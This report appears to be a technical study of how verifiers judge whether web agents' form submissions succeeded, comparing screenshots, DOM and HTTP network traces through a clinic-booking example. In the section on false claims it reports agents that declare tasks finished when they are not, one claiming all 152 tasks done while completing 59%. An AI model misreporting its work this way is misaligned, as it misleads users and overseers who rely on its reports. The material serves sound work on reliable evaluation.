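# Network responses as reward evidence for web agents that submit forms

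## What happens when an agent submits a web form

A web agent is an AI model that operates a browser to carry out a task described in words, such as ordering a spare part or renewing a permit. The model works in a loop. Software gives it a picture or text description of the current page, the model picks an action, the browser performs it, and the software returns the changed page. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how reliably web agents work, ran three test suites, and a language model picks the actions in all of them. One of the three is WebArena, which has 812 tasks. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes how an agent works there. It reads the page's underlying structure as text and acts with a simulated mouse and keyboard across several tabs.

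Many of these tasks end with the agent submitting a form. Whoever trains or tests the agent has to know whether the form went through, but training involves far more runs than people could check by hand. Instead, a verifier, which is a program or another AI model, decides whether each run succeeded. In training, its verdict becomes a reward, a number (here usually 1 for success and 0 for failure) that makes the behaviour leading up to it more or less likely in future. The obvious thing for a verifier to check is the page on the screen. It can also check the messages that pass between the browser and the site's server, and the two can indicate different outcomes.

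This report uses one example throughout. A user asks an agent to book an appointment at a clinic for 14 May at 10:00. The agent opens the clinic's website, finds the booking form, enters the patient's name, picks the date and time, and clicks the "Book" button.

### From the click to the redrawn page

When the agent clicks submit, the browser first tests each field against the constraints that the page declares. If a field fails, the browser sends no request, though the user will probably see a message next to the field. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, the part of the HTML standard that covers form fields and their submission, specifies this procedure. MDN's *Using HTML form validation and the Constraint Validation API*, a guide for web developers, lists the usual constraints, such as making a field compulsory or setting a minimum and maximum date. If the clinic's form sets 30 April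 as the latest date, an attempt to book 14 May fails this check.

A field's value can also differ from what the agent typed. WHATWG gives the example of a user who types "three" into a field that expects digits. The field's internal value doesn't change, and that value is the one used for submission.

These checks are easy to bypass, even by accident. According to MDN, a script that calls the form's `submit()` method skips them. Limits on text length apply only to text that a user has entered, so an agent that fills in fields by script may exceed them without being stopped. Both guides therefore tell developers to check everything again on the server.

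Once the fields pass, the browser fires a "submit" event, a signal that scripts on the page can listen for and cancel. If no script cancels it, the browser collects the names and values of the fields, encodes them, and sends them to the address that the form specifies. It does so over HTTP, the protocol by which browsers send requests and servers return responses. The data in the body of the request is its payload, and in the clinic's case it might look like this:

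`patient=Ana+Ruiz&date=2027-05-14&time=10%3A00`

(The plus sign stands for a space and `%3A` for a colon.)

Every request has a method. GET is for retrieving something from the server, and a form that uses it puts its data in the web address. POST is for sending data in the request body for the server to process, and the first use listed in the HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor, is sending "the fields entered into an HTML form". When the agent looks up which times are free on 14 May, the browser normally sends a GET request, and it sends many more to load the page's images and scripts. The booking itself is normally a single POST request. This is the submission request, the one that instructs the server to make the task's final change.

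On the server, a program splits the payload back into names and values. Its developers decide what it does with them. MDN's *Sending form data* gives displaying the data, storing it in a database and sending it by email as possibilities. The clinic's program would presumably check that the patient is registered and that 10:00 is still free before it saves anything.

Then the server returns a response, which opens with a three-digit status code. The first digit gives the class:

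- 2xx: the server received, understood and accepted the request.
- 3xx: the browser has to do something further to complete the request, usually fetch another address.
- 4xx: the request is faulty, or the server cannot or will not fulfil it.
- 5xx: the request looked valid and the server failed to carry it out.

A fifth class, 1xx, holds interim notices that come before the final response. A redirect is a 3xx response that names another address, which the browser usually loads automatically. Many sites answer a successful POST with a redirect to a confirmation page, so that reloading that page does not submit the form again. The body of a response can be a whole web page or JSON such as `{"status": "confirmed", "id": 4821}`, a plain-text format of named values that programs can read easily.

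Last, the browser redraws the page, and the agent gets its next observation.

### Full page loads and background requests

When an agent submits a classic web form, the browser leaves the form and displays the page the server returns, or the page a redirect leads to. If a clinic's booking program refuses a booking, for example, the same program also writes the page the agent then reads, so the page has a fair chance of matching the program's decision.

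Many newer sites handle form submission with JavaScript. MDN's *Sending forms through JavaScript* describes web apps that use the form only to collect input. When the user clicks the button, a script cancels the browser's built-in submission, sends the data with the `fetch()` function, reads the reply, which is often JSON, and updates the relevant part of the page. The address bar may not change, and most of the page stays as it was.

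The difference matters for scoring because, with a background request, the server supplies data and the site's own script determines what appears on the screen. How accurately the page reflects that data depends on the script. MDN's sample code parses the JSON reply and logs it to the developer's console, without checking the status code or displaying anything on the page. That is fine for a teaching example, but it shows that a message such as "Your appointment is booked" appears only if a developer wrote code to display it, and under whatever condition the developer chose.

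### What each kind of record contains

A screenshot records how the page looked at one moment, including colours, layout and any pop-up covering the form. It does not show anything below the bottom edge of the window.

The DOM (document object model) is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, including headings, fields, buttons, text and elements that the user cannot currently see. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, observe that neither the DOM nor a screenshot gives a complete view of the page. The DOM makes explicit what an element is for, which can be unclear from pixels, while a screenshot keeps visual relationships that are lost from the simplified text trees many agents read.

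A network trace is the list of requests and responses from a browser session, often saved as a HAR (HTTP Archive) file. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the documentation for the WebArena-Verified scoring system, a HAR file holds each request's address, method and headers, the response's status code and body, the timing, and any redirects. The document also lists what the system's trace checks cannot establish, including how the page looked, whether particular text appeared on it, and the state of its scripts.

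An agent that works from screenshots and the DOM does not see this traffic. According to MDN, browsers do not display HTTP requests to the user, who has to open the developer tools to see them. With a POST request, the data does not appear in the address bar either. An agent that clicked "Book" therefore knows what it entered and what came up afterwards, but it cannot directly see the payload or the status code, both of which are available to a verifier with the trace.

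### How a verifier can be wrong

Verifiers differ in which record they read. WebArena's original checks come in two kinds, as *ColorBrowserAgent* sets them out. For a question, the verifier compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. For a task that changes something, a program inspects the site after the run, through the database, the site's own programming interface or the DOM. In the second case the score is

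`Success = I[Validate(s_T)]`

where `s_T` is the state of the site at the end of the run, and `I[...]` is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. On live websites, where the tester has no such access, a language model may act as judge; *WAREX* reports that the WebVoyager suite works like this. WebArena-Verified reads network traces, and it is in current use: *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a common interface for agents that use the web, reports results on 789 of its tasks from an evaluator that checks final responses and recorded interactions.

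Any of these can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed run that the verifier counts as a success, for example when the page displayed a confirmation but the clinic has no appointment on file. A false negative is a successful run that the verifier counts as a failure, for example when the appointment exists but the verifier was looking for the words "Booking confirmed" and the page displayed "See you on 14 May". In a test, both kinds of error distort the score. In training, they also affect the agent's behaviour, since a false positive rewards whatever the agent did in the failed run.

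Dong and colleagues audited 150 published runs that five test suites had scored as failures. Two AI models labeled every run, and two groups of people labeled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had in fact done the task, so the verdict was a false negative. Another 7 (4.7%) involved broken tasks that no agent could have completed as set. In the clinic example, this would happen if the booking system were down all day, and the appointment would be missing through no fault of the agent. False negatives made up 5 of 23 runs for WebArena and 0 of 24 for WorkArena, whose verifier checks records in the site's own system, but these samples are too small to show which method is better. The audit could not measure false positives, which are probably the more worrying error for a training reward, because it included only runs that had been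 scored as failures.

### Five questions about one submission

It is better for a verifier to split the question "Did the booking go through?" into five questions, because the answers are in different records.

1. What did the page display after the click? A screenshot or the DOM contains the answer.
2. What did the browser send? The network trace contains the submission request and its payload.
3. What did the server answer? The trace contains this too, as a status code, any redirects and the body of the reply.
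4. What did the site store? Only the clinic's database, or a later look at the patient's list of appointments, can settle it.
5. Was that what the user asked for? Somebody or something has to compare the stored appointment with the request for 14 May at 10:00.

Success at one stage of a form submission does not guarantee success at the next. Suppose a clinic's script cancels the browser's built-in submission, displays "Your appointment is booked", and then crashes before sending its own request. A screenshot would show the confirmation even though the clinic never received the booking.

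The server can also reject a correct payload. For example, another patient may take the 10:00 slot while the agent is still typing the name, and the server then returns a 4xx code. Web tasks are prone to this because they depend on remote state that keeps changing. Dong and colleagues point out that the same action can have different consequences depending on whether the user is logged in, what happened earlier in the session, and what other services have changed.

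A server can also return a success code without storing an appointment. In the RFC Editor's standard, one of the 2xx codes, 202, means that the server has accepted a request but not finished processing it, and the server may never act on it. The standard gives the example of a process that runs once a day. Suppose the clinic collects requests during the day and confirms them at night, and the nightly run drops the booking because the doctor is on leave. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so a trace that ends when the agent stops will contain the 202 but no sign of the dropped booking. More generally, HTTP does not define how a server stores anything, as the standard states in its passage on PUT, a method for replacing a resource.

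The site can also store an appointment that the user did not want. The calendar on the form opened at June, and the agent clicked on 14 without noticing that the month was wrong. The browser sent a well-formed request, the server accepted it, the database stored an appointment for 14 June at 10:00, and the page displayed a confirmation. A verifier that checks only for a 2xx code would give the full reward, but one that compares the payload with the task would detect the wrong month.

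A submission can also succeed without the page showing it. Another success code, 204, comes with no content, and the RFC Editor's text leaves it to the browser's side to show the user that the action worked. If the clinic's script doesn't do this, the form stays unchanged on the screen even though the appointment for 14 May is in the database. A verifier that relies on screenshots would then record a false negative. The agent sees the same unchanged form and may well click "Book" again. A repeated POST can repeat its effect, so the patient could end up with two appointments.

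## Why a page can look successful when the submission failed

After most form submissions, the page shows the outcome accurately. If a clinic's server stores an appointment, for example, the page displays a confirmation, and if the server refuses it, the page displays an error. A page state is deceptive when it would lead a careful reader who knows the task but cannot see the server to the wrong conclusion about what the server recorded. This doesn't have to be intentional, and the cause is usually an ordinary design choice or a bug.

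A page is deceptive if it shows a confirmation when no appointment was recorded, or an error message when one was. A spinner that never stops is not deceptive, because it doesn't support either conclusion.

In research on web agents, "deceptive" can also describe a page element. *Don't Click That* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a click landed on a legitimate element, an ineffective area or a deceptive element. An advertisement that looks like a "Book" button would be deceptive in this sense because the agent could click it by mistake. A deceptive page state can appear even after the agent clicks the right button.

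### False claims and misreadings

A verifier can also reach a wrong verdict when the page is accurate but the agent's claim is false. For example, the clinic's page might display "This time is no longer available" while the agent tells the user that it has booked the appointment.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) compares how often agents declare a task finished with how often they complete it. Its six mock websites, including a rail-ticket shop and a hotel search, log events such as an item being added to the basket. A run succeeds only if the log contains every event the task requires, with the right values. Across 24 combinations of model and control software, the largest gap was 41 percentage points, for a combination that declared all 152 tasks finished but completed 59% of them. The gap includes every kind of failure, so an agent that reports success after choosing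 the wrong fare counts the same as one that reports success without pressing the submit button.

A verifier can guard against false claims by not accepting an agent's claims as proof. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that operate phones, desktop computers and websites. This verifier can use the agent's closing message to find something worth checking, but cannot treat the message alone as proof that the agent met a requirement. The judge in *OS-Themis* (2026) is similarly prompted never to count the agent's history as proof without visual confirmation.

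The judge can misread an accurate page. *RMSWeb* (2026), a paper on training web agents, examined cases in which a screenshot judge wrongly failed a run. In about 37% of these cases, the screenshots proved success, but the judge overlooked some of them. In about 21%, the judge reasoned badly, for example by inventing requirements or by failing a valid booking search because it had no matches. In the rest, the agent read the deciding facts in the DOM, and the screenshots did not show them.

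A better judge would remove many of these misreadings, and a strict rule about the agent's report would deal with false claims. A deceptive page state is harder to handle, because the judge can read the page correctly and still be wrong about whether the submission succeeded.

### How a page comes to display a success that did not happen

Many sites display a change before the server has agreed to it. Developers call this an optimistic update, and they use it because waiting feels slow. On the clinic's site it would work like this:

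1. The agent clicks "Book".
2. A script immediately adds "14 May, 10:00" to the list of appointments on the page.
3. The browser sends the submission request.
4. The server replies, perhaps a second later.
5. If the server refused the booking, the script takes the appointment off the list again.

Until the script corrects the list, the page shows an appointment that does not exist. A screenshot taken during that time can look exactly like one from a real booking. If the agent stops right after the click, that screenshot may also be the last one in the record.

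React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, has a function called `useOptimistic` that lets a page display a change while the request is still running. According to React's documentation, if the action behind the update fails with an error, the page normally goes back to what it displayed before. The developer decides whether to show an error message, so an appointment displayed as booked may vanish without explanation. TanStack's *Optimistic Updates*, a guide for web developers, warns that a change may fail after the page has displayed it. It says the app can usually fetch the data again, which replaces the false entry with the server's true state. If a server fault prevents that too, the app can restore the old value from a saved copy.

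These remedies work only if the script detects the failure. The browser's `fetch()` function raises an error when the connection breaks, but not when the server replies with a 4xx or 5xx status code. A script that never checks the status code can treat an error response as a success and leave the appointment on the list until somebody reloads the page.

A simpler mistake is to tie the success message to the click. The clinic's script might contain these two lines:

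```
fetch("/appointments", { method: "POST", body: formData });
showMessage("Your appointment is booked");
```

The browser starts the request and displays the success message without waiting for the reply, so the message appears even if the server rejects the submission. Unlike an optimistic update, this code has no step to remove the message if the submission fails.

A page can also hold a change only in its own memory. *WebRISE* (2026), a test of AI-generated web pages, describes a page that accepts what the user creates but later loses it. On such a page, the clinic's new appointment would appear to be saved until the next reload. This could affect training too, because developers now use AI to build practice sites for agents. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write 65 websites for this purpose, although people then reviewed every site and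 fixed the faults they found.

Some pages look finished before the agent has sent anything. A long booking form often ends with a summary that lists the patient, date and time above a "Confirm" button. A judge that checks the screen against the task will find every detail the user asked for. Sun and colleagues describe the general problem that a run can appear successful even though the agent's edits remain unsaved. A careful reader would notice that nobody has pressed "Confirm", so the summary is not strictly a deceptive page state. It becomes one if a script hides the button when it is clicked and then crashes before sending the request.

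An error message outside the visible area is another borderline case. The clinic's form might display "Enter a valid phone number" beside a field at the top while the window shows only the bottom, where everything looks complete. The full page is accurate, but the screenshot omits the message. A judge with access to the DOM could find it.

An old copy of a page can also make a failed submission look successful. Browsers and servers cache pages, meaning they keep copies to save time. Suppose the clinic records the appointment and then cancels it because the doctor is on leave. If the agent opens "My appointments" and gets a copy saved before the cancellation, it will still show the appointment.

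The page text a model reads can also be older than the screenshot. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested models on 735 questions about the state of websites, phone apps and desktop programs. In 225 of them, the page structure and screenshot came from live websites and disagreed without any editing by the researchers. The models were nearly always right when they had only the screenshot, but when they also had outdated page structure, they followed it on up to 88% of the questions. The study is about agents, but judges are often the same kind of model, so giving a judge the page text may add some errors while removing others.

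### Successful submissions that the page does not show

A page can also look unsuccessful when the submission succeeded, for similar reasons. A site that avoids optimistic updates has to wait for the server before showing the result. Epic React's *How React Suspense Works Under the Hood*, a tutorial for developers, points out that users may then stare at a spinner and wonder whether anything has happened. If an agent runs out of steps at that moment, its last screenshot shows a spinner, even if the server stores the appointment a second later.

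The connection can also break after the server stores the appointment but before the browser receives the reply. On a page with optimistic updates, the script would treat this as a failure and remove the stored appointment from the list. Of TanStack's two remedies, fetching the data again would bring the appointment back, while restoring the saved copy would leave it off the list.

### How accurate screenshot judges are

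AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, April 2025) was a large early test of AI judges for web agents. Experts labeled 1,302 runs from five test suites, with four language models acting as agents. The judges had to decide whether each run succeeded, whether it had side effects and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no judge reached a precision above 70%. Precision is the share of true successes among the runs a judge passes, so at least 30% of the runs that would have earned a reward had failed.

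AgentRewardBench also showed that the rule-based checks in common benchmarks tend to under-report success, which fits the false negatives Dong and colleagues found in their audit. Developers in 2025 could therefore use rules, which missed real successes, or judges, which counted too many failures as successes.

Even the experts' labels are open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled successful and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the agent was asked to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

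Rosset and colleagues then built their own judge, the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it cannot fit them to what the agent did. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. It grades the run twice, once from the agent's actions and text and once with the screenshots, because a difference between the two grades may expose a false claim. Finally, it decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

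They compared it with two older judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the list of actions. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labeled 140 runs, and outside annotators labeled another 106. The table gives false positives as a percentage of failed runs and false negatives as a percentage of successful runs.

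| Judge | Underlying model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

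This is strong evidence for screenshot judges, because most of the false positives disappeared without any access to the server. Rosset and colleagues credit the design of their judge, but the newer model seems to account for much of the drop in false positives. On the 140 runs, it cut WebVoyager's rate from 45% to 10% with no change to the prompts. However, it also made the older judges reject many more successful runs. The Universal Verifier's design avoided part of that increase, though it still rejected almost a third of the successful runs.

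The published rates imply that only about 60 of the 140 runs failed, so even a judge with no false positives on those runs could have a true false-positive rate of around 5%.

The annotators judged each of the 106 runs twice, first independently and then after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, and the comparison uses the later labels. Of the 34 judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Using the later labels may therefore make the older judges look worse than they are. The choice of labels matters little for the Universal Verifier's false-positive rate, which was 5% against the independent labels, but its false-negative rate against those labels was 62%.

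There is also a more general case for judging actions from screenshots. *VisCritic* (2026) compares screenshots from before and after each action, on the grounds that an action's results are visible on the screen as pixel changes, such as a button changing colour or a dialog opening. In its example, an agent clicks "Share" instead of "Order", and the next screenshot clearly shows the mistake.

Many of the failures in current tests are visible in this way. On WebTailBench, one of the test suites in Rosset and colleagues' study, the Universal Verifier counted an average of 1.08 hallucinations and 0.79 selection errors in each Fara-7B run. A selection error is a wrong choice of product, place or value. A judge with the screenshots can see that an agent invented a price in its answer to the user, which a network trace would not normally reveal. The case for relying on screenshots is weaker for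 form submissions, because the result that matters is in the clinic's database and the screenshots show only what the site's script drew.

### What a judge cannot learn from the screen

Suppose two runs of the same task have identical actions and screenshots, ending with "Your appointment is booked". The server stored the appointment in one run, but in the other the page's script crashed before it sent the request. A judge given only the task, actions and screenshots receives the same input for both runs, so it cannot tell which one succeeded, however capable the underlying model is.

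Let `q` be the share of failures among all runs that produce this recording. A judge that passes them all is wrong in a share `q` of cases, and a judge that fails them all is wrong in a share `1 − q`. No judge can have an expected error rate below

`min(q, 1 − q)`

on these runs. If `q` is 5%, the most accurate policy is to pass every run, and every hidden failure becomes a false positive.

The limit applies only while the recordings stay identical. If an optimistic update fails and the appointment vanishes from the list two seconds later, a screenshot taken after that shows the failure. The Universal Verifier suits this case because it considers every screenshot and prefers the later one when two are equally relevant. A verifier can also decline to decide when its evidence is insufficient, as Sun and colleagues' does, or it can collect new evidence. In a separate paper also called *VeriCUA*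 (2026), a second agent inspects the live site after the run.

The low error rates would be more reassuring if the tests contained hidden failures that the researchers could recognise. In Rosset and colleagues' study, the outside annotators saw the task, the criteria and the recording of the run, but not the sites' databases. If a page had displayed a false confirmation, they would probably have labelled the run a success. The judge would have done the same, and the comparison would have counted its verdict as correct. A false-positive rate near zero therefore means that the judge rarely passes a run that people would fail from the same recording, but it doesn't measure how often the page itself was wrong.

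Some of the tasks also end before any submission. Under the study's rules, an agent without permission to complete a transaction succeeds if it stops at the "critical point", the last step before the transaction. In one task, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon, but the success criterion was to take the purchase only as far as the critical point. The site never receives an order in such a run, so there is no server decision that the page could show incorrectly.

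Other tests use failures that are easy to see. Pham-Dinh and colleagues built a judge that reads the server's request log as well as screenshots. They tested it on 183 successful human demonstrations and two failed versions of each, one that stopped before the last required step and one that was empty. The judge was right in 98.2% of the 549 cases, but none of the failures was a complete run with a false confirmation. In an audit of 120 real agent runs, the judge's accuracy was 92.2%. *WAREX* adds faults to existing test suites, but it simulates network errors by delaying pages and showing an error page, and the researchers expect the agent to notice and refresh.

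The tests by Sun and colleagues come closer because they take their reference verdicts from each suite's own checks on the state of the device. A judge that read only the recorded screens passed 15.4% of the runs that failed those checks on Android phones, 27.9% on desktop computers and 24.8% in scientific software. These rates combine hidden failures with ordinary misreadings, and none of the three suites is about web forms, so they cannot show how common deceptive page states are on the web.

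Sun and colleagues ran their verifier on the Android tasks first with access to the screen alone, and then with access to files and app data as well. With the extra access, it reached a verdict on more runs and recognised more of the successes, while its false positives stayed the same. Every additional correct verdict depended on a file or stored app data, so the screen alone had not been enough to settle those cases. On recorded WebArena runs, where the verifier had only the recording, it could not settle 23% of cases and used its first guess instead.

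## What status codes, redirects and JSON replies show

A network trace can show that only one of two runs sent a submission request, even when both runs end with the same screenshot. But in many failed runs, the browser sent the request and the server answered it, so a verifier also has to interpret the response.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the HTTP standard also known as RFC 9110, specifies that each request gets exactly one final response. Under the standard's rules for POST, reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, the server chooses the status code "depending on the result of processing the POST request".

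### What each code means after a POST

The table lists the status codes a verifier is most likely to encounter after a form submission. The definitions follow the standard, except for 429, which comes from an extension, RFC 6585. The standard uses "resource" for anything with a web address, but the table uses "record" because the resource here is usually the new appointment.

| What the code means | What it leaves open | What to look at next |
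|---|---|---|
| **200 OK**: the request succeeded, and the body gives the action's status or results | What the action was, and whether it created a record | The body of the reply |
| **201 Created**, with a Location header: the server fulfilled the request and created a record at the address in the header | Which values the record holds | The body, or a later request for that address |
| **202 Accepted**: the server accepted the request but has not finished processing it | The outcome | A status address, if the reply has one |
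| **204 No Content**: the server carried out the request and has nothing more to send | Which values the server stored | The payload, and any later request that loads the record |
| **302 Found**: the record is temporarily at another address | Whether the server processed the payload | The new address, and the method of the next request |
| **303 See Other**: an indirect answer to the request is at another address | Whether that answer is a confirmation or an error | The new address and what it returned |
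| **307 Temporary Redirect**, **308 Permanent Redirect**: the record is at another address, and the browser should repeat the request there with the same method | The outcome | The repeated POST and its reply |
| **400 Bad Request**: the server cannot or will not process the request because of an apparent fault in it | What the fault is | The error text, then any later attempt |
| **401 Unauthorized**: the server did not apply the request, because it lacked valid login details | Whether the agent logged in and tried again | Any later attempt |
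| **403 Forbidden**: the server understood the request and refuses to fulfil it | The reason, which may have nothing to do with the login | The error text |
| **409 Conflict**: the request conflicts with the current state of the record | What it conflicts with | The error text and any earlier attempt |
| **422 Unprocessable Content**: the request is well formed, but the server could not process the instructions in it | Which value caused the problem | Errors listed by field |
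| **429 Too Many Requests**: the browser has sent too many requests in a given time | Whether the same booking would succeed later | Any later attempt |
| **500 Internal Server Error**: an unexpected condition stopped the server from fulfilling the request | Whether it stored anything before the fault | The patient's list of appointments |
| **502 Bad Gateway**, **504 Gateway Timeout**: a server that passes requests on got an invalid reply, or none in time, from the server behind it | Whether the server behind it made the booking | The patient's list of appointments |
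| **503 Service Unavailable**: the server is overloaded or down for maintenance | Whether the same booking would succeed later | Any later attempt |

Some success codes are stronger evidence than others. A 200 is weak evidence by itself because sites also use POST for searches. The standard recommends this when a GET search would put sensitive details in the web address. The clinic might use POST to look up Ana Ruiz's patient record, and a 200 for that lookup would not show whether the booking succeeded.

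A 201 is the most specific success code. MDN's *201 Created* says that the server creates the new record before it returns the response. UKHSA's *should have location header in 201 response*, a guideline from the UK Health Security Agency, says the reply should include the new record's address, and its example is a service for submitting test results. However, a verifier that accepts only a 201 would reject many real successes. Nottingham (2022), in *Building Protocols with HTTP*, a guide to good practice for software that uses HTTP, warns developers against expecting a 201 every time, because the reply may be a redirect or come from a proxy that requires a login.

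Most 4xx codes are good evidence that the request changed nothing, but they don't always mean the run failed. Suppose the agent clicks "Book", sees no change on the page and clicks again. The first POST gets a 201, and the second gets a 409 because the patient now has an appointment at that time. A verifier that reads only the last reply would wrongly mark this run as failed.

A 5xx code does not prove that a submission failed. After a 504, the clinic's booking program may still be working and may store the appointment a few seconds later. The verifier should return "undecided" until it has checked the list of appointments.

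A verifier will sometimes receive a code that its developers did not plan for. It can reasonably follow the HTTP standard, which requires software to treat an unrecognised code like the first code in its class. An unfamiliar 471, for example, counts as a 400.

### Post/Redirect/Get

TheServerSide's *Redirect After Post* proposed the name Post/Redirect/Get for the common practice of answering a successful form submission with a redirect, so that reloading the page does not submit the form again.

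With Post/Redirect/Get, a booking works like this:

1. The browser sends the POST with the patient's name, the date and the time.
2. The clinic's program checks the values and stores the appointment, which gets the number 4821.
3. The server replies with a 303 and the header `Location: /appointments/4821`.
4. The browser requests that address with GET.
5. The server loads appointment 4821 from the database and returns a page that displays it, with a 200.

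Reloading the page now repeats only the GET, which changes nothing.

The redirect in step 3 is better evidence than a bare 200, which a program could return without having saved anything. In the sample code in Marko's *Preventing Duplicate Form Submissions*, a guide for developers, the program saves the user's reply to an invitation and then builds the redirect address from the saved record's identifier. It cannot build that address until the save has returned the identifier.

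Step 5 adds a second piece of evidence. In this design, the server builds the confirmation page from the database, so the page shows what the server stored, not just what the browser sent. If the database had no appointment 4821, a correctly implemented server would return a 404 instead.

A redirect alone, however, proves little about whether the server accepted a form. In TheServerSide's design, the server also redirects after rejecting a form, sending the browser back to the form page to display the errors. A rejected booking and an accepted one may therefore both produce a 303 and differ only in the redirect address.

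An identifier in the redirect address can also lead a verifier to mistake a rejected form for a successful one. One version of the design assigns the new item an identifier when the user opens the form and keeps it when the server stores the item. A rejected form would then redirect to an address that contains the same identifier. The verifier can check whether the identifier appeared in the trace before the POST. If it did, the redirect does not show that the server created anything.

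A form submission can succeed without a redirect. Form pages in Wagtail, a system for building websites, return their success page directly by default, according to Wagtail's *How to use a redirect with Form builder to prevent double submission*. The verifier then receives a 200 status code and has to read the page in the response body to tell whether the submission succeeded.

### Why the whole redirect chain matters

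One redirect can lead to another, and the browser normally follows them all without showing the steps. Suppose the patient's login expired while the agent was filling in the form:

```
POST /appointments     302   Location: /login
GET  /login            302   Location: /appointments
GET  /appointments     200
```

The server sends the browser to the login page. A stored cookie renews the login automatically, and the login page sends the browser back to the address it came from. This time the browser uses GET, so the server returns the patient's list of appointments. The last response is a 200 from an address that looks right, but the server never processed the booking.

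The payload disappeared at the first redirect. The standard allows a browser to change a POST into a GET after a 302, and its historical note explains that most browsers came to do so. The codes 307 and 308 exist for sites that need the browser to keep the method:

```
POST /appointments            307   Location: /v2/appointments
POST /v2/appointments         303   Location: /v2/appointments/4821
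GET  /v2/appointments/4821    200
```

Here the clinic has moved its booking program to a new URL. The trace contains two POST requests with the same payload, but both belong to one booking. A verifier that reads only the first POST would find no outcome, and one that counts POST requests might report a double booking.

According to *303 See Other*, a reference page for developers, most web services and server frameworks send a 302 where a 303 would be correct. A verifier should therefore give more weight to where the redirect led and what the server returned there than to which of the two codes it finds.

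### What a JSON reply adds

Status codes have general meanings that apply to every site. Nottingham advises developers to put anything specific to their own application in the body and headers of the message, so that common software such as proxies can handle the codes without knowing the application. HTTP has no code for "on the waiting list", for instance. A verifier that needs to know whether the clinic confirmed the appointment or merely noted a preference has to read the body, which might look like this:

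```
{"id": 4821,
 "patient": "Ana Ruiz",
 "starts_at": "2027-05-14T08:00:00Z",
 "doctor": "Dr. Vidal",
 "status": "confirmed"}
```

The identifier, 4821, suggests that the server created a record, for the same reason that an identifier in a redirect address does. It also lets a verifier look for this exact appointment later, instead of any appointment for the same patient.

The server has echoed back the name and time. Comparing them with the payload can reveal that the server interpreted a value differently from what the agent meant. The comparison has to allow for differences in format. If the clinic is in Madrid, 08:00 in universal time on 14 May is 10:00 local time, so this reply matches the task, although a plain text comparison would report a mismatch.

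An echo is weaker evidence if the server just copied the payload into the reply. A trace cannot show directly whether that happened, but values the browser never sent are a useful hint that the server did more than copy. The agent didn't choose a doctor, so "Dr. Vidal" must have come from the clinic's side.

The status field can qualify a success code. A server may correctly return a 201 with `"status": "awaiting approval"` because it has created a record of the request, which a receptionist will decide on later. The run succeeded if the user asked the agent to request an appointment, but the outcome is still open if the user asked for a booked one.

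When a server refuses a request, the response body usually explains why. The HTTP standard recommends that servers include an explanation with 4xx and 5xx responses and indicate whether the condition is temporary. A reply such as `{"errors": {"phone": "Enter a phone number"}}` indicates that the agent left something out, so the failure is clearly its fault. If the reply is `{"errors": {"time": "This time is no longer available"}}`, the agent may have done everything correctly and lost the slot to someone else.

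### Five traces from the clinic

The following traces come from one task, booking 14 May at 10:00 for Ana Ruiz, on versions of the clinic's site that follow the standard.

In the first, the site uses Post/Redirect/Get:

```
POST /appointments
     patient=Ana+Ruiz&date=2027-05-14&time=10%3A00
303  Location: /appointments/4821
GET  /appointments/4821
200  (a page with the appointment's details)
```

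The verdict is success because the payload matches the task, the number 4821 did not appear earlier in the trace, and the server then returned a page for the new appointment. The verifier should still check the date and time on that page, because the server could have moved the booking to another slot.

The second site sends the form with a script:

```
POST /api/appointments
     {"patient": "Ana Ruiz", "date": "2027-05-14", "time": "10:00"}
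201  Location: /api/appointments/4821
     {"id": 4821, "date": "2027-05-14", "time": "10:00",
      "status": "confirmed"}
```

One exchange like this is also enough to support a verdict of success. The verdict would be the same even if the page had frozen on a spinner, which a screenshot judge could easily have scored as a failure.

In the third trace, the server rejects the form:

```
POST /api/appointments
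     {"patient": "Ana Ruiz", "date": "2027-05-14", "time": "10:00"}
422  {"errors": {"phone": "Enter a phone number"}}
```

This submission failed, but the run may still succeed, since a capable agent would read the error, add the number and submit again. The verifier has to check the rest of the trace for a later POST before it judges the run. If there is none, the run failed.

The fourth site handles bookings in batches:

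```
POST /api/appointments
     {"patient": "Ana Ruiz", "date": "2027-05-14", "time": "10:00"}
202  {"status": "queued", "check": "/api/requests/77"}
```

The trace supports neither success nor failure. Under the standard, a 202 reply should describe the request's current status and point to somewhere the user can follow it. *202 Accepted*, a companion page to the one on 303, gives an example of a reply that links to a status address. If the clinic's page checks `/api/requests/77` every few seconds, the trace may contain the final outcome further down. Otherwise, the verifier has to request that address itself or leave the run undecided.

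In the fifth trace, the agent left a compulsory phone number blank and the browser's own validation stopped the form:

```
GET  /appointments/new                   200
GET  /api/free-times?date=2027-05-14     200
     (the agent clicks "Book"; no request follows)
```

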